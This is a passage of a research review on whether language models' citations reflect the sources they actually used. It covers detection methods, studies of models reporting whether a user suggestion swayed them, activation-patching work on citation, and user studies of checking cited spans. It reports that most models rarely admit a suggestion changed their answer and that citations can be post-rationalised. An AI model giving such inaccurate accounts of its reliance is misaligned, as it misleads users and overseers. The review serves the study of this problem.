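The support check did no better than chance, and three other entailment models did about as badly. This is expected for ordinary citations, because a post-rationalised citation can fully support the answer.

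Abbas and colleagues take their result as confirmation of this argument, but the experiment doesn't quite test it, because the edited passages no longer support an answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the value the model gave for 96.5% of the answers from the passages and for none of the 35 answers from memory. A program that searched the cited passage for that value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model gave the answers from memory a higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21), so it evidently wasn't detecting wrong dates, much as Verma's judges accepted the wrong page of the right court case. The general argument still seems correct for unedited passages, where the date in memory matches the date on the page and even a perfect judge of support couldn't distinguish the two kinds of answer.

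Methods that remove passages did only a little better. ContextCite itself, which the team ran on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. One likely reason is that when a method deletes the passage supporting 1977, the model can still get that date from other passages or from memory, so it doesn't have to choose between two dates.

The best method looks at the disputed value itself and compares the model's prediction there with and without the passages. If the model was already fairly sure of 1977 before it read anything, the passages change little. The trouble is that this measures what the model knew, and knowing a date doesn't mean answering from memory. Of the 220 claims where Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided, only 13% turned out to come from memory when the passages disagreed. (For the values it couldn't produce unaided, the figure was 3%.)

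That makes the method hard to use as a warning system. Suppose a missed answer from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm. If a share P of the warnings are correct, warnings do more good than harm only when

P × c > 1 − P, or P > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing an answer from memory is as bad as a false alarm, warnings help only when more than half of them are correct. The best rate for any model was 45%, because answers from memory are rare and false alarms soon outnumber them. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, more than 25% of warnings must be correct, and warnings would have reduced the total harm from both kinds of error by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by at most 7% for any other model.

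The test also made the method's task easier by supplying the position of the disputed value. When a program had to scan every number in the answer instead, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method needs the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, and companies don't generally provide these probabilities for their strongest models.

### Asking the model what it relied on

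Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether a model can report whether it used a source. The sources were mostly suggestions from the user. A typical prompt asked a trivia question and added, "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to answer and then finish with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

To check the line, the researchers asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or had not adopted the suggestion. They left out the cases in between.

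A model that always writes "none" would be right most of the time, because most suggestions have no influence. The study therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model names an influential suggestion and how often it refrains from naming one that had no influence. Always writing "none", always naming the suggestion, and guessing at random all score 0.5.

Eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of these models, along with Qwen3-8B before and after the training described below.

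| Model | Named an influential suggestion | Named one that wasn't influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

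Most of the models hardly ever reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini usually mentioned the suggestion whether or not it had affected the answer, so its mentions were no better evidence of the suggestion's influence.

The training method, CREDIT, reuses the test. The model answers questions with and without a piece of information, and software uses those answers to determine whether the information was influential. The software then rewrites only the last line of each response to match that finding and trains the model on the edited responses, so nobody has to label anything by hand. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86 on the study's main test of 105 questions.

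Part of that gain is easier to achieve than it looks. A model seldom arrives at a wrong suggestion by itself, so naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it already works well. In the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't work nearly as well for users who see only the answer. The acknowledgements in the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which would help a developer who reads them, but the final line stayed at 0.50, no better than chance.

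The results most relevant to document-grounded dialogue come from a smaller test with passages that argue for wrong answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the passage in 98% of cases where it was influential and 65% of cases where it wasn't. After training, it did so in 86–92% and 21–38% of cases, respectively. The untrained model tended to credit a document whether or not it was influential, which is the opposite of the bias with suggestions. This is also the concern with an agent that always displays a span. The test didn't include the commercial models, so their scores of 0.50 to 0.66 apply to user suggestions and may not carry over to documents.

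A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on other kinds of information. For search tool output, for example, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

The study does not count a source as influential if it only confirms what the model would have said anyway. If the agent would tell the father "five years" without the page, the correct last line is "none", even if the agent found the rule on the page. This definition is useful to someone who wants to know whether the page and the model support the answer independently. It would be an odd instruction for an agent on a government website, which ought to show the rule in every case.

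### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, by Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss, looks for the parts of a model that determine whether it cites. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a typical question asked for the capital of Uganda. In one run the model was also given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was given an irrelevant sentence of the same form. It was instructed to cite the document only if it had used it.

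The researchers then copied activations, the numbers that one part of the network passes to the next, from one run into the other. This is called activation patching. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Let D be how strongly it prefers the bracket. The effect of a patch is

score = (D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

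When the researchers patch the irrelevant run, a score of 1 means the copied part was enough to fully restore the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

No single part controlled the decision. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. The process seemed to begin by matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and when the word appeared again in the question, the model carried forward something like a flag that the document had mentioned it. Copying the activation at that one word between runs could switch the citation on or off, although the question was identical in both.

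Amplifying some of the relevant parts of the model by 20% also restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. This is good evidence that these parts affect how the model cites.

Whether the citations were unfaithful is less certain. If the model cited because it had taken its answer from the document, one would expect its internal state at the word "Kampala" to be central to the decision to cite. That state wasn't among the most decisive points, so van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing and answering may be separate processes that run in parallel. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't check how much the two processes share.

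The experiment's design also made name matching likely to stand out. The irrelevant sentences were random facts of the same form, presumably about other subjects, so checking for "Uganda" was enough to tell whether the document was relevant. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't give the capital, such as one about its population. If the model cited that sentence after "Kampala", that would show it was matching names and ignoring the rest. The pasted words in the Heath Ledger example suggest this behaviour, though in a different model. The study covers one fairly small model, short factual questions and mostly a single document at a time.

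### Four versions of "use"

These studies all ask whether a model used its source, but each one tests something different.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Added a phrase from the answer to another document | Citations of that document | 12–57% of trials, depending on the document |
| Abbas and colleagues | Replaced a value in the passages | Answers that kept the old value | 1.2–15.7% of decided cases, depending on the model |
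| Zhou and colleagues | Removed a suggestion | Correct reports of whether it had changed the answer | Balanced accuracy of 0.50–0.66 for commercial models |
| *How Do LLMs Cite?* | Copied activations between two runs | Change in the preference for citing | Citing depends heavily on matching names |

Suppose the passport agent learned the five-year rule in training but follows the page whenever the two disagree. Without the page, it still answers "five years", so by the standard of Zhou and colleagues the page had no influence. If someone changes the 5 on the page to a 6, it answers "six years", so by the standard of Abbas and colleagues the answer came from the page. Both conclusions are correct because they compare the real page with different alternatives: no page in the first case, and a page with a different rule in the second. Wallat and colleagues require that the document causally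 affected the statement, but they don't say which comparison to use.

Neither test predicts what the agent would do if someone pasted "five years" into the paragraph about photographs, because that depends on how the agent chooses citations. A model could take every answer from the right sentence and still cite the wrong one. The reverse is also possible.

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. The 57% is a share of planted phrases, the 15.7% is a share of values that software could find and edit, and balanced accuracy isn't a share of citations. The models also range from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-6.1-sol. None of the rates is the figure people usually want, which is the share of ordinary citations in a current system that the model didn't use. The closest are probably the 4.6% and 8.5% that Abbas and colleagues found with small date changes, but those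 come from two open models well behind the current ones.

The agency behind the passport page mainly needs to know whether replies will change when the rule does. It can test this with fairly little effort, and without access to the model's internals, by editing a copy of the page and asking again. The new value should be plausible, and it has to replace the old one everywhere, including in headings. The dialogue history also needs checking, because if the agent told the father "five years" in an earlier turn, it could repeat that value from the history without using either the page or its memory from training.

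## Studies of readers who check the spans

The agency can edit the passport page to test the agent, but the father can only check the reply against the span. Researchers have measured how long such checks take, how many errors people catch, and how much they trust the replies. A gain on one measure can come with a loss on another. The father may save time by glancing at a quotation, but if it reassures him and he accepts a wrong reply, he would have been better off reading the page.

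### Time to check

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared answers that ranged from bare quotations to free rewriting. Seven systems answered 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one trained annotators were then timed as they judged whether each sentence's citations supported it.

Answers made up of direct quotations were the quickest to check. Rewording the same quotations added over 40% to the time, and the slowest answers took about three times as long. Readers only need to make sure that an exact quotation hasn't been taken out of context, but they must also compare a reworded one with the original. The slowest answers came from GPT-4 writing without sources, with software adding citations afterwards. Only 43% of their sentences had full support, so readers probably spent some of the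 extra time looking for evidence that wasn't there.

Quotations alone often made poor answers. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system joined nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. Annotators rated the freest answers as much as 200% more useful than the most literal ones. A reworded reply with a quotation beside it is easier to read than quotations alone, but it leaves the reader with two texts to compare.

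Precise pointers save time even when the source is a table. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 summarized basketball games using the names of table cells in place of numbers, and software then filled in the numbers. Readers could hover over a number to see which cell it came from. Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with these links and two without. The links cut the average checking time by 20% and made people slightly more confident, but no better at spotting errors. With only about 120 judgments with links and 120 without, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

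*HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that shows evidence for answers from web agents, AI systems that browse websites for a user. With the evidence views, people finished 23 of their 46 correct checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 when they didn't have the views. They were also faster with the views. But these figures leave out incorrect checks, so they don't show whether the evidence helped people catch more errors.

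### Errors caught

The best-known warning comes from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), which had language models highlight key facts in a question and mark the same facts in the answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, taking at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

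*PageGuide* (2026) found a more encouraging result with 92 people and a browser extension that marks the evidence on the web page itself.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three aids for checking an AI's answers. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

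| Comparison | Seconds per check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: no highlights → highlights | 62 → 47 | 79% → 84% | 72% → 55% |
| *PageGuide*: no marked evidence → marked evidence | 82 → 71 on right answers, little change on wrong ones | 71% → 86% | 60% → 70% |
| Irons and colleagues: article → three paragraphs | 46 → 33 | 91% → 84% | 74% → 81% |
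| Irons and colleagues: article → explanation | 46 → 25 | 91% → 98% | 74% → 41% |

The percentages for Irons and colleagues are estimates from each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. If a is the share of right answers accepted and w the share of wrong answers caught, then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6. For the group with three paragraphs, this is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647) / 0.6, or about 0.81.

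Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81–86%, but the groups behaved very differently. People with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, including more than half of the wrong ones. People with the paragraphs were too suspicious and rejected some right answers.

Whether highlighting is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. At the rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured, highlights would lead readers to accept about 54 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. The highlights would do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a right one, which it could easily be for a medicine dose. If only 750 of the answers were right, the highlights would do about as much harm as good even if both mistakes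 were equally bad.

The harm in that study is also better established than the benefit. The 17-point loss on wrong answers probably isn't due to chance, but the five-point gain on right answers could easily be, since results varied a lot between students and each group had only about 30.

Marking evidence may have hurt in one study and helped in another because readers differed in how much help they needed to find it. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, both groups already had the whole question in front of them, so the highlights only directed their attention. An arithmetic answer can copy every number correctly and then add them up wrongly, and highlighting the copied numbers makes the answer look more careful than it is. On a web page, a reader may not find the relevant passage at all without help. Neither study tested this explanation.

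The span beneath an agent's reply is more like the three paragraphs than the explanation, because it gives readers text to judge without giving a verdict. But software picked those paragraphs by matching words. A span chosen by the model that wrote the reply is more likely to make the reply look good, so it may cause some of the same overconfidence that the explanation did.

### Trust without checking

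Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations came from a web search that ran after the chatbot had answered, so they did not influence the answers. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with links from other people's questions.

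Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjustment for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points, and each of the two estimates had a standard error of about 0.09, so the effect could be zero, although Ding and colleagues wrote in their abstract that even random citations increased trust. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

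People who checked citations also gave lower ratings, but checking may not have reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much of the extra trust was misplaced.

Displaying sources prominently may also persuade readers. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people write short essays with a chatbot's help on controversial questions, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Of four designs, only a sidebar that kept sources beside the text increased agreement with the topic's claims, compared with showing no sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) tested the same design in another experiment, with 372 people. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher on critical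 thinking than the other groups, according to an automated assessment of their work. The sidebar can presumably help people who read the sources and also persuade some who don't read them.

### How often people look

In ordinary use, people seldom open citations. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the results. The participants clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to these pages.

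The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers collected the summaries some weeks after the searches and counted only the first three sources. The reported figure also doesn't measure how often people read a quotation already on the screen. There seem to be no public data on this for any agent that displays spans.

People asked to judge an answer don't necessarily open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every system, while most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had one, and hovering showed only a web address.

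Layout affects how often people check sources. In the 2025 experiment by He and Liu, people hovered over sources about 25 times each when the sources were always visible, and about four or five times when they had to open a list or hover over a marker to see them. Some of those hovers were probably the mouse crossing the screen. People rarely clicked through to the original page in any design, averaging less than one click each. They clicked least when hovering showed a short preview, perhaps because they felt the preview was enough.

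Readers can check evidence at much higher rates when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents behind boxes on the same screen. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside pages, people clicked them only 10–28% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because participants in the newer study only had to decide whether to rely on the AI and had up to five minutes for each claim.

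Even so, they accepted 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how many errors the evidence prevented. It does suggest avoiding explanations of the verdict, because when the AI added them, the share of people who opened all the documents fell from 83% to 55–57%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

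### When a span helps

Opening the source seems to matter most, though some of the evidence comes from people who chose to open it. In a small think-aloud study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. On their first attempt, they accepted 9 of its 13 wrong answers. Across the whole study, they reached a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where they looked at sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

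The larger experiment that followed found that adding clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. This is the best evidence against the view that citations only make people credulous. But Warren and colleagues point out that people clicked the sources only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had chosen good sources. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the sources' names rather than reading them.

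There is much less evidence on span length. The results for three paragraphs suggest that people can check a reply against a moderate amount of text faster than against a whole article without missing more errors, at least for simple facts. But none of these experiments compared a short quotation with a longer one for the same reply.

The effect of expertise is also largely untested, because most participants were students or online workers. Irons and colleagues expect professionals who compile data to be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. A benefits adviser might also know that a rule has exceptions and look for them, while a first-time claimant would not. But an adviser who handles fifty replies a day may stop looking.

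Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that they preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions. This is some evidence that people want to see sources when a mistake would be serious. It doesn't show that they check those sources more carefully, and participants in these experiments had little to lose by being wrong.

### The sentence after the span

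Suppose a licensing page says, "You can renew online. If your licence was suspended, apply by post." A driver with a suspended licence asks how to renew. The agent replies, "You can renew online," and displays the first sentence. She compares the two and finds that they match word for word, but she can't discover the exception from what is on her screen, however carefully she checks.

A careful reader of the aspirin claim in the medical audit could have noticed that the 12 weeks were missing from the quotation. In the driver's case, the missing detail is in neither the reply nor the span, so the span would pass both a verbatim check and a check that it supports the reply. A reader given a direct quotation still has to check its context, and she needs the surrounding text to do that.

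Showing the driver the next sentence would give her a chance to catch the problem, but she would have more to read. Irons and colleagues found some signs of this trade-off when they looked separately at lists and summaries, which often draw on several parts of an article. People with the whole article judged these answers more accurately than people with the AI's explanation. They also did better than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The group with paragraphs accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they could see that something was missing and were cautious. The driver's span looks complete, so she has no such sign that anything is missing.

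Highlighting the span in its place on the page, as *PageGuide* does, can limit the extra reading. People using it caught more wrong answers, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the surrounding text from the effect of marking the evidence. A direct test would use a span followed by a sentence that states an exception, and show one group the span with its neighbouring sentences and the other group the span alone. Some people in the first group would probably still miss the exception, because the highlight would draw their eyes to the span.
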